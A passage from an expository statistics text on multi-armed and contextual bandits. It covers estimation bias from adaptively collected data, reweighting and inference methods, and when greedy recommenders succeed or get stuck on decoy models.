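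Past rewards affect how many patients each treatment gets, so a treatment that starts badly ends up with little data. In a contextual problem, past rewards also affect which patients get each treatment. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and the two groups are equally large, so A would cure 60% of all patients. A rule that learns this pattern will give A mainly to younger patients. If they make up 90% of the patients who get A, its recorded cure rate will be 76%. A model that includes age corrects for this, but other problems remain even when all patients are alike.

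### The choice probabilities cancel

Write $H_{t-1}$ for the record before round $t$, and $e_t(a)$ for the choice probability, the probability with which the rule picks action $a$ in that round. The probability of the whole history multiplies together, round by round, the probabilities of the context, the choice and the reward:

$$P(H_T\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t)\;e_t(a_t)\;P(r_t\mid x_t,a_t,\theta).$$

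The rule calculates $e_t$ from the record alone, so for a given record it is the same for every value of $\theta$, and so are the context probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(H_T\mid\theta)=\text{constant}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t\mid x_t,a_t,\theta),$$

which is the log-likelihood of an ordinary sample plus a constant. The constant affects neither the maximum-likelihood estimate nor the posterior.

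For example, suppose A fails, B succeeds, and the third patient gets A and recovers. Under Thompson sampling with uniform priors, the third patient gets A with probability 1/6, so this record has probability $(1-\theta_A)\,\theta_B\cdot\tfrac16\cdot\theta_A$. If a coin flip had determined the third treatment, the factor would be 1/2. Either way, the maximum-likelihood estimates are 50% for A and 100% for B, and A's posterior is $\text{Beta}(2,2)$.

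The rule for choosing treatments affects how often each record occurs. This record is three times as common under coin-flip assignment as under Thompson sampling, and it never occurs under a greedy rule. An estimate's average over many repeated trials therefore depends on the rule, even though the formula for the estimate does not.

### Why the averages come out low

Suppose treatments A and B each have a true cure rate of 50%. Each is tried on one patient, and the third patient gets whichever did better, with a coin flip breaking ties. The table tracks A's average (cures divided by patients treated with A) for each of the four equally likely results from the first two patients.

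| First results | Greedy: chance that A is third | Greedy: A's expected average | Thompson: chance that A is third | Thompson: A's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cures, B fails | 1 | 0.750 | 5/6 | 0.792 |
| Both cure | 1/2 | 0.875 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Both fail | 1/2 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| A fails, B cures | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.042 |
| Mean | | 0.4375 | | 0.4583 |

By symmetry, B's expected average is the same. Both treatments look worse than they are, even though every outcome is recorded correctly and the third patient's treatment is equally likely to succeed or fail.

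If A's first patient recovers, its average is 1, and a second patient would lower it to 0.75 on average. If the first patient doesn't recover, the average is 0, and a second patient would raise it to 0.25 on average. The greedy rule gives A a second patient with probability 3/4 after a recovery and 1/4 otherwise, so it tends to correct averages that are too high and leave those that are too low. In this example, the resulting downward bias is one eighth of the gap between those two probabilities. Thompson sampling narrows the gap from 1/2 to 1/3, which removes a third of the bias. Only a rule that ignores the first results, such as a coin flip, removes all of it.

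Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this holds quite generally. Their theorem requires that a better average for an action never make the rule less likely to choose it, and that when the rule doesn't choose an action, that action's results not affect which other action it chooses. Under these conditions, every action's expected average is at or below its true mean, with equality only if the action's own results never affect how often the rule chooses it. The theorem covers greedy, epsilon-greedy and some upper-confidence-bound rules, and they extend it to Thompson sampling.

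The result is compatible with the "winner's curse", in which the best-looking option in a study is usually overrated. Both effects occur in the three-patient example. Under the greedy rule, the treatment with the higher average at the end has an expected average of 0.6875. But which treatment leads varies from trial to trial, and each treatment taken on its own has an expected average of 0.4375.

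In one simulation, Nie and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of Thompson sampling, each with 100 rounds and five actions with normally distributed rewards. At least three of the five average rewards were below their true means in 67% of trials, compared with 50% for independent samples. The bias usually matters most in short trials, but it can last indefinitely under a greedy rule, which can abandon an action permanently. With two actions whose true means were 1 and 0.75, the average rewards under the greedy rule were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds.

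Bayesian intervals are a partial answer to this. If the true cure rates were drawn from the prior, 95% posterior intervals would contain them in 95% of trials, whatever rule chose the treatments. But this coverage, like Bayesian regret, is an average over the prior. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) warn in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that purely Bayesian estimates can do poorly when the true values are fixed.

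### When the model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the model is correct, in which case uneven data only make some estimates less accurate than others. If the model is wrong, the choice of data also determines the values that the estimates converge to.

Suppose the expected reward of an action $x$ is $x^2$, but the decision-maker believes it is a straight line. All actions so far have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. With normally distributed noise, maximum likelihood means least squares, and for a large sample the fitted slope and intercept are

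$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\frac{1/12}{1/12}=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[x^2]-1\cdot\mathbb{E}[x]=\frac13-\frac12=-\frac16.$$

The line $x-\tfrac16$ is never off by more than 0.17 on the range visited. At $x=3$ it predicts 2.83, and the truth is 9.

Drawing from the posterior doesn't help, because it allows only for uncertainty about which line is best, given that some line is right. With noise of variance 1 and a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the prediction at $x=3$ is $\sqrt{76/n}$ after $n$ observations. With 10,000 observations that is 0.09, so nearly every draw gives a prediction between 2.6 and 3.1. If $x=3$ becomes available alongside a familiar option known to give a reward of 5, Thompson sampling will choose the familiar option just as reliably as the greedy rule.

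If the earlier actions had been spread between 2 and 3, the fitted line would have been about $5x-6.17$. This line predicts 8.83 at $x=3$, which is nearly right, but −6.17 at $x=0$, where the true value is 0. More data from either range only makes the decision-maker more certain of the line fitted to that range.

The problem gets worse when a trial also uses the wrong model to choose its next data point. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses Thompson sampling with two actions, normally distributed rewards and two candidate models, both wrong. Its example is a firm that learns about demand from its own sales. The figures below are invented to fit the paper's cases, with noise of variance 1.

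| | Revenue at high price | Revenue at low price | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 | low |
| First pair, model 1 | 5 | 3 | high |
| First pair, model 2 | 2 | 6 | low |
| Second pair, model 1 | 8 | 6 | high |
| Second pair, model 2 | 5 | 7 | low |

With the first pair, each model is right about the price it recommends and wrong about the other. Sales at the high price support model 1, which leads to more sales at the high price. The posterior eventually concentrates on one model, and early luck determines which. If it is model 1, the firm permanently charges the high price and loses 1 in every round. Thompson sampling with the correct model never abandons the better treatment for all later rounds because of a bad start, but it can here because neither model allows for both prices doing well.

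With the second pair, following either model's recommendation produces evidence against that model, so the posterior never settles and the firm keeps switching prices in a market that isn't changing. A round at the high price shifts the log-odds by an average of 4.5 towards model 2, and a round at the low price shifts them by an average of 0.5 towards model 1. These shifts have to balance in the long run, so the firm charges the high price in a tenth of all rounds and loses 0.1 per round on average. Regret grows in proportion to time with both pairs. The posterior does converge when one model fits better at both prices, though that model may still recommend the wrong price.

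### Weighting by the choice probabilities

An estimate of an action's value doesn't have to rely on a reward model. If a rule gives A to a patient with probability 1/6, then on average one in six such patients gets A, and that patient can stand in for all six. Inverse-probability weighting applies this idea to the whole record:

$$\hat Q(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_t=a]}{e_t(a)}\,r_t.$$

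Given the past, the indicator equals 1 with probability $e_t(a)$. This cancels the denominator, so each term's expected value is the action's true mean reward. The sum is therefore unbiased as long as $e_t(a)$ is never zero. The plain average is biased because it divides by the number of times the rule took the action, a number that depends on the rewards.

In the three-patient example, A's weighted estimate is the average of its first result and the weighted third result. Under Thompson sampling, its expected value is exactly 0.5, but individual estimates can be absurd. If A fails, B succeeds, and the third patient gets A and recovers, that cure counts as six and A's estimated cure rate is 300%. The weighted estimate has a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the biased average.

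This trade isn't available with the greedy rule. After A has failed and B has succeeded, the rule chooses A with probability 0, so no patient in that branch receives A and can be weighted to represent the missing ones. The weighted estimate then has an expected value of 0.4375, the same as the plain average. A rule that is greedy in every round chooses each treatment with probability 0 or 1, except when it breaks ties by coin flip. Thompson sampling already includes the randomness that the weights require.

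Longer trials have a milder form of the same problem. Hadad and colleagues consider a trial of two identical treatments that splits the first half of its patients equally, then gives 90% of the second half whichever treatment is ahead. Each patient's outcome has mean 0 and variance 1. When the number of patients $T$ is large, each plain average has a bias of about $-0.27/\sqrt T$. This is small, but it stays at about 18% of the average's standard deviation however large the trial. Weighting removes the bias but raises the mean squared error by nearly 60%. It also gives the estimate heavy tails, because the weights are large in trials where the treatment fell behind and small in trials where it led.

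Nie and colleagues compared several repairs in trials of 8 to 40 rounds. For epsilon-greedy data, weighting gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average. Another method took two samples each time, one for choosing and the other for estimating. This is unbiased, but it uses only half the data for estimation, and its error was 1% to 35% higher than the plain average's. Their own method maximises the likelihood conditional on the sequence of choices. The choice probabilities no longer cancel, because the probability of making that sequence of choices depends on $\theta$. In these short trials, the method removed more than four fifths of the bias and cut the mean squared error by 1% to 60%. It requires the experimenter to know the selection rule exactly and to add noise to its choices during the trial.

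Weighting also requires the choice probabilities, which Thompson sampling doesn't calculate. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, cites a 2018 paper on choosing artwork at Netflix that called this the main drawback of Thompson sampling. He derives exact formulas for the probabilities under Beta posteriors with any number of actions. With two actions, his formula gives the 5/6 in the table above. For normal posteriors, including those of linear models, each choice probability is a multivariate normal probability that standard software can evaluate.

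With these probabilities an analyst can also estimate how a different rule would have performed, by multiplying each reward by the new rule's probability of choosing that action divided by the old rule's. This works only if the old rule gave some probability to every action the new one might choose. Jeunen tested the method on simulated recommendations with ten actions, using records from another randomised rule to estimate the reward of a Thompson sampling rule. The estimates converged to the true value as the number of records rose from 100 to a million.

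### A minimum for every action

With Beta or normal posteriors, Thompson sampling's choice probabilities never reach zero, but they can get close enough to make the weights enormous. Experimenters often set a minimum probability to prevent this. With two treatments whose cure rates differ by ten percentage points, a constant minimum of 0.1 loses at least 100 cures over 10,000 patients, and the loss grows in proportion to the size of the trial.

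A minimum probability that shrinks over time loses far fewer cures than a fixed one. Hadad and colleagues use $\tfrac1K t^{-0.7}$ for $K$ actions. For two treatments and 10,000 patients, this guarantees only about 25 patients on the worse treatment and loses two or three cures. The guaranteed number still grows faster than a logarithm, so in a long enough trial this minimum forces bad actions to be used more often than they would be under the best possible rule.

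Their estimator first subtracts a prediction of the reward, which reduces variance without introducing bias, and then gives less influence to rounds in which the action was unlikely. In the simplest version, each round's extra weight is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t(a)}$. Without it, a round's weighted reward has variance roughly proportional to $1/e_t(a)$. The extra weight makes every round contribute about the same amount to the total variance, so no single patient's outcome can dominate the estimate.

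In tests of Thompson sampling on three actions for up to 100,000 rounds, ordinary 95% intervals around the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the actions were equal or nearly equal. Intervals around the reweighted estimate had roughly the right coverage, even for a clearly inferior action with only about 50 observations. But when the actions differed greatly, the plain average often had the smaller mean squared error.

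### Intervals when the treatments are nearly equal

Bias is one reason ordinary intervals fail. Another is that they take the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which relies on the error being normally distributed. With adaptive data, this holds if the number of times the rule takes each action becomes predictable in a long trial. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that under Thompson sampling with normal posteriors, an action's count becomes predictable if and only if the action is inferior or is the only best one. If several actions tie for best, their shares remain random however long the trial runs.

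Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, simulated 10,000 trials, each with two identical actions and 10,000 rounds. The first action's share of the rounds was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so in about a fifth of such trials one action would get more than 90% of the rounds.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, trace this to a feedback loop. Suppose A and B have equal means and rewards of variance 1, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are their counts after $t$ rounds. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the errors of their averages, divided by the standard errors. The probability that the next round goes to A is

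$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_B}{t}}\,W_A-\sqrt{\frac{N_A}{t}}\,W_B\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The averages become more accurate as data accumulate, but $W_A$ and $W_B$ don't shrink, because their standard errors shrink at the same rate. The same noise that makes the final estimate wrong has therefore also been steering the sample sizes all along.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause the same problem in trials of realistic length. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, simulated Thompson sampling with 25 batches of patients and choice probabilities kept between 0.05 and 0.95. Coverage fell below 95% when the difference between the actions was small compared with the noise, which is when a reliable interval matters most.

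Their repair compares the treatments separately within each batch. The choice probabilities don't change during a batch, so each comparison behaves like one from an ordinary randomised trial. The method then divides each difference by its standard error and combines the results. In simulations with batches of 25 and a minimum choice probability of 0.1, it controlled false positives better than the reweighted estimator in trials of up to about 300 patients. From about 500 patients, the reweighted estimator was also reliable and was slightly better at detecting real differences. Comparing within batches also cancels out any drift in outcomes over time that affects both treatments equally.

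Another approach changes the sampling rule. Halder and colleagues multiply the posterior variance by a slowly growing factor before each draw. This divides the expression inside $\Phi$ by the square root of that factor and weakens the feedback. The counts then become predictable, and ordinary intervals are valid in the limit. They prove this when at most two actions tie for best. Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any number of ties and show that adding a bonus for rarely tried actions has the same effect.

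Both papers call the increase in regret modest or mild, which is true in the limit because the factor can grow as slowly as one likes. The increase is larger with the settings that produced good coverage in their simulations. For 10,000 rounds, both papers' settings make the factor about 10. By the limiting formula, the algorithm then chooses an inferior action in about 7.5 times as many rounds as standard Thompson sampling does.

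The analyst can also leave standard Thompson sampling unchanged and base intervals on a distribution other than the normal. Han shows that the error in the estimate for a tied action, divided by its standard error, has a limiting distribution that depends only on how many actions tie. The analyst can simulate this distribution to get the interval, but has to estimate or assume the number of ties. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) also uses simulation and reports reductions of up to 50% in interval width and estimation error. Other intervals hold under any selection rule and at every moment of the trial, but Bibaut and Kallus (2024) note in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* that the inequalities behind bandit algorithms can make inferences overly conservative.

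Fewer repairs are available for contextual bandits. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) gives an estimator with valid normal intervals, provided that exploration never stops completely. Designing the rule so that ordinary intervals work is harder. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) does this for a family of randomised rules in bandits without contexts, with near-optimal worst-case regret, but leaves the contextual case open. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a general trade-off between low regret and predictable treatment counts.

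### Patients in the trial and patients after it

A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful if one treatment has hardly any patients. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies from health research and describes one simulation with 116 patients and two treatments. A rule based on the Gittins index, which scores each treatment on both its expected reward and what might still be learned about it, gave 87.9% of patients the better treatment, compared with 50% under an equal split. The chance of detecting that the treatments differed was 23.7% under the index rule and 90% under the equal split.

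The conflict is sometimes milder. In another simulation from the review, with 600 patients, an adaptive design gave 58.4% of them the better treatment and detected the difference in 85.0% of trials, compared with 74.2% for an equal split. The adaptive design used patients' characteristics in both the allocation and the analysis, while the equal split used only a simple test, so the adaptive allocation alone doesn't explain the higher detection rate.

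Researchers who propose adaptive designs often don't check the estimates those designs produce. Song and colleagues found that 26 of 32 studies measured the chance of detecting a real difference and 23 of 32 measured the rate of false positives. Only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimates, and 5 of 12 measured how often the intervals contained the true value. Each total includes only the studies for which that measure was relevant.

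## A recommender that always follows its best-fitting model

A video site might refit its reward model after each visit and always show the item with the highest predicted reward. If it fits the model by least squares, which is maximum likelihood for Gaussian noise, it picks the reward function with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. In a trial of two treatments with no context, a greedy rule can settle on the worse treatment after a single patient does badly on the better one by chance. A recommender often has more information, because a rating for one item can help predict the rewards of others and because its visitors differ. Whether it still needs to explore depends on what it can infer about the items it isn't showing.

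### The case for not exploring

When a recommender shows a visitor a worse item in order to learn, that visitor is worse off, while the benefit goes mostly to later visitors. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) notes that this can look unfair, and that in medicine it may be unethical or even illegal. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) adds that an inappropriate advertisement may lose a customer permanently.

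A system that only exploits is also cheaper to design and run. On some platforms the operator can't impose exploration, because users choose for themselves. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that shoppers who read earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best are collectively following a greedy rule. Nobody can force them to try a product without reviews.

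The fairness argument is much stronger when a greedy rule would have found the best item anyway than when it gets stuck, because a stuck rule gives a worse item to everyone who comes later.

### Decoys

Suppose item 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 and item 2 has 0.5, and each observed reward includes Gaussian noise with variance 1. The site considers two reward functions possible: the true one, (0.6, 0.5), and an alternative, (0.3, 0.5), under which item 2 is better. Both functions predict an average reward of 0.5 for item 2, so a site that shows only item 2 can never learn which function is true.

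Slivkins and colleagues call such an alternative a decoy. If $f^*$ is the true reward function with best action $a^*$, then a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ with best action $a_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoy when

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*).$$

Suppose the site starts with one warm-up reward for each item. The decoy fits better whenever item 1's average is below 0.45, halfway between 0.6 and 0.3. This happens on the first reward with probability 0.44. If it doesn't, the site keeps showing item 1, and a few bad rewards can still pull the average below 0.45. Overall, the site ends up showing item 2 permanently with probability about 0.81. It then loses 0.1 per visit, so the expected loss over 10,000 visits is about 800.

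Thompson sampling doesn't get stuck here. Suppose both functions have equal prior probability and item 1's first reward is 0. The posterior probability of the true function drops to 0.47, so the next visitor still sees item 1 with probability 0.47. Each time a visitor sees item 1, the log-odds of the true function rise by 0.045 on average.

Now suppose the site knows that the two expected rewards sum to 1.1, and considers the pairs (0.1, 1.0), (0.2, 0.9) and so on up to (1.0, 0.1). The site may at first wrongly prefer item 2. But item 2's rewards will average 0.5, and its expected reward is at least 0.6 in every pair where it is the better item. Once the site learns that item 2's expected reward is 0.5, it also knows that item 1's is 0.6. After $n$ rewards from any mix of the two items, the greedy rule chooses wrongly with the normal tail probability $\Phi(-0.05\sqrt n)$. These probabilities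 add up to about 200 expected mistakes, each losing 0.1, for a total loss of about 20 however long the site runs.

A problem with no decoys is self-identifiable, meaning that for every inferior action, knowing its exact expected reward is enough to conclude that it is inferior. The site can draw this conclusion about item 2 in the second version of the example, but not in the first.

Prices can produce decoys as well. Suppose a shop sells $10-p$ units at price $p$, so its revenue peaks at 25 when the price is 5. If the shop believes that it sells $12-1.5p$ units, it will charge 4 and earn only 24. It will sell six units, exactly as it predicted, so its sales will give it no reason to change its model. Bastani and colleagues recount earlier proofs that a greedy seller can converge to such an "uninformative" price.

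### Why the greedy rule recovers or gets stuck

The main theorem of Slivkins and colleagues covers finite sets of possible reward functions. It requires that the true function is in the set and that each function has a unique best action. Let $\Gamma(f)$ be the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other function in the set, on any action. For $K$ actions and $T_0$ warm-up rounds, if no decoy exists, the greedy rule's expected regret satisfies

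$$\mathbb E[R(t)]\le T_0+\left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^2 O(\log t).$$

If a decoy exists and the warm-up data contain one reward per action, then with probability at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2)}$ the greedy rule takes the decoy's best action in every later round, so its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

For the first half of the proof, suppose the rule has taken an inferior action $a$ many times. The average reward from $a$ is then very probably within $\Gamma(f^*)/2$ of its true mean. Any function that is wrong about $a$ is off by at least $\Gamma(f^*)$, so its squared error on $a$ grows in proportion to the number of times the rule takes $a$. Noise gives the true function some error too, but its total squared error against the average rewards is only about $K$, up to logarithmic factors. After roughly $K/\Gamma(f^*)^2$ trials, again up to logarithmic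 factors, every function that is wrong about $a$ fits worse than the true function, so the best-fitting function must be right about $a$. Since there are no decoys, $a$ can't be the best action under that function, and the greedy rule stops taking it.

The second half combines two events. First, the warm-up reward of every action other than $a_{\text{dec}}$ falls within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of what the decoy predicts. Second, the average reward of $a_{\text{dec}}$ stays within the same distance of its true mean in all later rounds. The decoy predicts that mean correctly, so when both events occur it is always the best fit, and the rule never takes another action. The two events depend on different rewards, so they are independent, and each has positive probability.

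Under this theorem, the greedy rule's successes owe little to the rule itself. Slivkins and colleagues consider any algorithm that stops taking an action once the data show, with high confidence, what its expected reward is and that it is inferior. All such algorithms have sublinear regret when no decoy exists, whether or not they explore, though the amount of regret may differ greatly between them.

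### Small probabilities and warm-up data

The theorem's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small. In the two-function example, $K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2$ is 2/0.09, or about 22. If the unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be about two in ten billion, while the actual probability is 0.81. The theorem determines whether regret eventually grows in proportion to time, but it gives little information about how likely a given site is to get stuck.

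More warm-up data lowers the chance of getting stuck. In the example, the chance falls from 81% to about 12% with 100 warm-up rewards for item 1, and to about two in a million with 1,000. Under the theorem's definitions, the greedy rule succeeds only if regret is sublinear for any amount of warm-up data, and fails if regret is linear for some amount. A site with a large initial dataset may therefore do well on a problem where the greedy rule fails by this definition. The amount of data needed depends on how similar the items are, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites earlier results in which the chance of failure remains substantial even after many initial samples.

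Requiring a finite set isn't very restrictive, since one can round rewards and parameters to a grid. For infinite sets with finitely many actions, Slivkins and colleagues prove a partial version. To prove success, they assume that knowing an inferior action's reward even approximately is enough to show that the action is inferior. To prove failure, they assume there is a decoy that isn't on the edge of the set, so that all slightly different functions are also possible. Some problems meet neither condition.

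### Visitors who differ

When visitors differ, a decoy is a reward function whose best policy is worse than the true best policy, but whose predictions for its own best policy are correct for every type of visitor. This condition is harder to meet when visitors vary more, because more predictions have to be correct.

Suppose each item has two features, coded as −1 or 1, and its expected reward is their weighted sum. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best item, (1, 1), has an expected reward of 0.75. Showing only the item (1, −1) reveals only that the first weight minus the second is 0.25. The weights 0.125 and −0.125 also fit this but make (1, −1) the best item. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems with fixed features have decoys like this one.

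If the features also depend on the visitor, the recommender learns different combinations of the weights by showing one item to different visitors. Here, two suitable visitors are enough to determine both weights. More generally, no decoy exists if each item's possible feature vectors span the whole space and can occur in any combination with those of the other items.

Bastani and colleagues study a harder version in which each item has its own weights, so a rating for one item provides no information about another. All items share the visitor's context vector $X$. Their main condition, covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0>0$ and every vector $u$,

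$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb E\!\left[XX^\top\,\mathbb 1\{X^\top u\ge0\}\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0.$$

The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much the contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition requires that when any plane through the origin splits the visitors into two groups, the contexts in each group still cover every direction. With two items, the greedy rule makes this kind of split, because it shows item 1 when $X^\top(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)$ is positive and item 2 when it is negative, where $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ are the estimated weights. Both items therefore keep reaching varied visitors no matter how bad the estimates are, and both estimates improve.

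After $t$ visits, the estimates have errors of roughly $1/\sqrt t$. The rule chooses wrongly only for visitors whose expected rewards from the two items differ by at most about that much. Under a further standard condition, the share of such visitors is also about $1/\sqrt t$. The expected loss per visit is therefore about $1/t$, and these losses add up to regret of order $\log T$, the best possible rate for this problem. Bastani and colleagues prove the same rate for rewards such as clicks, where the greedy rule fits a logistic model by maximum likelihood.

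Covariate diversity is a strong requirement. Suppose there are two items, and each one's expected reward is a multiple of a single feature $x$, spread evenly from −1 to 1. Both lines pass through zero, so whichever item looks better for positive $x$ looks worse for negative $x$, and each gets half the visitors. If the model includes an intercept, as most practical models do, one line can lie above the other over the whole range. The greedy rule then shows the lower item to nobody, and covariate diversity fails. Raghavan and colleagues similarly object that the condition makes each of any two items better than the other for a constant fraction of visitors, which excludes the case where one item is better for everyone.

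### Starting greedy and checking

A site may not know whether its visitors are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts with the greedy rule and switches to an exploring algorithm if the data start to look too uniform. For each item $i$, it keeps the matrix $\hat\Sigma_{i,t}$, the sum of $XX^\top$ over the visitors who have seen that item. After an initial period of $t_0$ rounds, it switches if

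$$\min_i\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma_{i,t})<\frac{\lambda_0t}{4}.$$

In the one-feature example, each item's matrix is just the sum of $x^2$ over its visitors, which grows by about 1/6 per round. Since $\lambda_0$ is also 1/6, the threshold grows by only 1/24 per round, so the algorithm will probably never switch. If an item stops reaching visitors, its sum stops growing and the threshold soon overtakes it.

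Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without covariate diversity, as long as its exploring algorithm's assumptions hold. With two items and covariate diversity, it probably never explores. If some item is inferior for every visitor, it always switches to exploring eventually, because no good algorithm would keep showing that item often enough to pass the test. The operator could then drop the item and stay greedy instead.

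In simulations with two items and three features, Bastani and colleagues compared Greedy-First with the plain greedy rule, two versions of Thompson sampling, an upper-confidence-bound rule and an algorithm with forced exploration. They ran each setting 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds. With covariate diversity, the greedy rule had the lowest regret, even when one version of Thompson sampling had the correct prior. Greedy-First never switched to exploration in this case, so it matched the greedy rule. With an intercept, the greedy rule's average regret grew linearly and Greedy-First did best. It switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in the other, which limited regret in those runs without adding exploration to the rest.

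They also turned four medical datasets into bandit problems by treating each possible classification as an action. The greedy rule and Greedy-First did best on two of them, brain recordings and eye movements. On a third, fetal heart monitoring, the greedy rule got stuck and Greedy-First did best.

The fourth dataset concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the greedy rule had the lowest regret even though it never assigned the high dose. The scoring counted every wrong dose equally, and few patients needed the high dose, so ignoring it led to fewer errors over the available data than learning when to prescribe it. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy rule would do badly if mistakes with high-dose patients counted more heavily. This case also weakens the ethical argument for not exploring, because the rule's good average result depends on giving the same small group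 of patients the wrong dose every time.

### A little variation in every context

The greedy rule doesn't need much context diversity. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts, then add a small amount of Gaussian noise to each one. Smoothed analysis tests whether an algorithm's bad cases survive small disturbances. When all items share one set of weights, the greedy rule's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. When each item has its own weights, their proof also requires initial data for every item.

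Raghavan and colleagues prove a stronger result for shared weights. They draw the contexts from a fixed distribution before adding noise, consider Bayesian regret, and let the greedy rule update its estimates only once every $Y$ rounds. The number $Y$ must be at least $1/\rho^2$ times some logarithmic factors, where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If any other algorithm has Bayesian regret $R_0(T)$ on a problem, then the greedy rule's Bayesian regret on that same problem is at most

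$$Y\,R_0(T/Y)+\tilde O(1/T),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. This version acts on the posterior mean. A similar bound holds for least squares when the prior is Gaussian and not too concentrated, with a larger additional term.

The proof shows that each batch of greedy data contains enough information to simulate a reward for any action another algorithm might have taken. Suppose the other algorithm would have chosen a context $x$ halfway between two contexts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ are in the greedy data. Since expected rewards are linear, $\tfrac12r_1+\tfrac12r_2$ has the right mean for $x$. Its noise has variance 1/2 rather than 1, so adding independent noise with variance 1/2 gives exactly the right distribution. Other contexts need other combinations, which the random variation makes available with high probability.

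After $t$ rounds, the greedy rule therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm has after $t/Y$ rounds, and it makes the best choice for the current visitor given that information. This limits how much lower the Bayesian regret of any other algorithm, including Thompson sampling, can be on such a problem, but the limit is loose. With $\rho=0.1$, $Y$ is at least 100 even before the logarithmic factors, so the guarantee could still allow the greedy rule's regret to be many times its competitor's.

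Greedy rules also work in some related settings. *Worst-case Performance of Greedy Policies in Bandits with Imperfect Context Observations* (Park and Shirani Faradonbeh, 2022) proves that regret grows only as a power of $\log T$ when the contexts are Gaussian and the decision-maker sees a noisy transformation of them. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), the rule uses its best estimates but is penalized for moving away from a random reference policy. A strong penalty keeps the policy's own choices random enough to explore, and the advantage fades as the penalty weakens.

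### Five hundred datasets

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) ran the largest of these comparisons, on 533 supervised datasets. They treated each label as an action and gave the algorithm feedback only on the label it chose, either whether it was right or how large its loss was. All the algorithms used linear models. They compared the greedy rule with RegCB, which uses confidence bounds; Cover-NU, which maintains a varied set of good policies; epsilon-greedy; and an approximation of Thompson sampling that trains several models on random resamples of the record and chooses according to one of them.

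The table gives the number of datasets where the greedy rule did significantly better minus the number where it did significantly worse. The algorithms learned from losses, which were either −1 and 0 or 0 and 1 for right and wrong answers respectively. The fixed settings cover 330 datasets, and the tuned settings cover 530.

| Greedy compared with | Fixed settings, −1/0 | Fixed settings, 0/1 | Tuned per dataset, −1/0 | Tuned per dataset, 0/1 |
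|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Approximate Thompson sampling | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

Bietti and colleagues call the greedy rule a surprisingly close second to RegCB. This fairly describes the first column, but the other columns are less favourable. Tuning helps algorithms with many settings more than the greedy rule, which has few, and an operator usually can't try every setting on the same visitors. Even with fixed settings, though, the greedy rule falls well behind RegCB when the losses are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0, although this change doesn't affect which answers are right.

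The datasets may also favour the greedy rule. Of the 525 with a single correct label per example, 404 have only two labels. In these, the two actions' rewards always sum to a known value, as in the example without decoys, although the tested algorithms didn't use this fact. On the 89 datasets with three or more actions in the fixed-setting comparison, the greedy rule was slightly behind RegCB and Cover-NU but ahead of approximate Thompson sampling by 22. On a set of news articles with 103 possible topics, its average loss was 0.215, lower than RegCB's 0.225 and approximate Thompson sampling's 0.251.

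These results support the greedy rule as a serious baseline. They are weaker evidence against Thompson sampling itself, since Bietti and colleagues suggest that resampling adds variance, which may explain the approximation's poor results. Bietti and colleagues also found that data collected by the greedy rule gave poor estimates of how other policies would have performed, a drawback that regret doesn't measure.

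### When varied visitors are not enough

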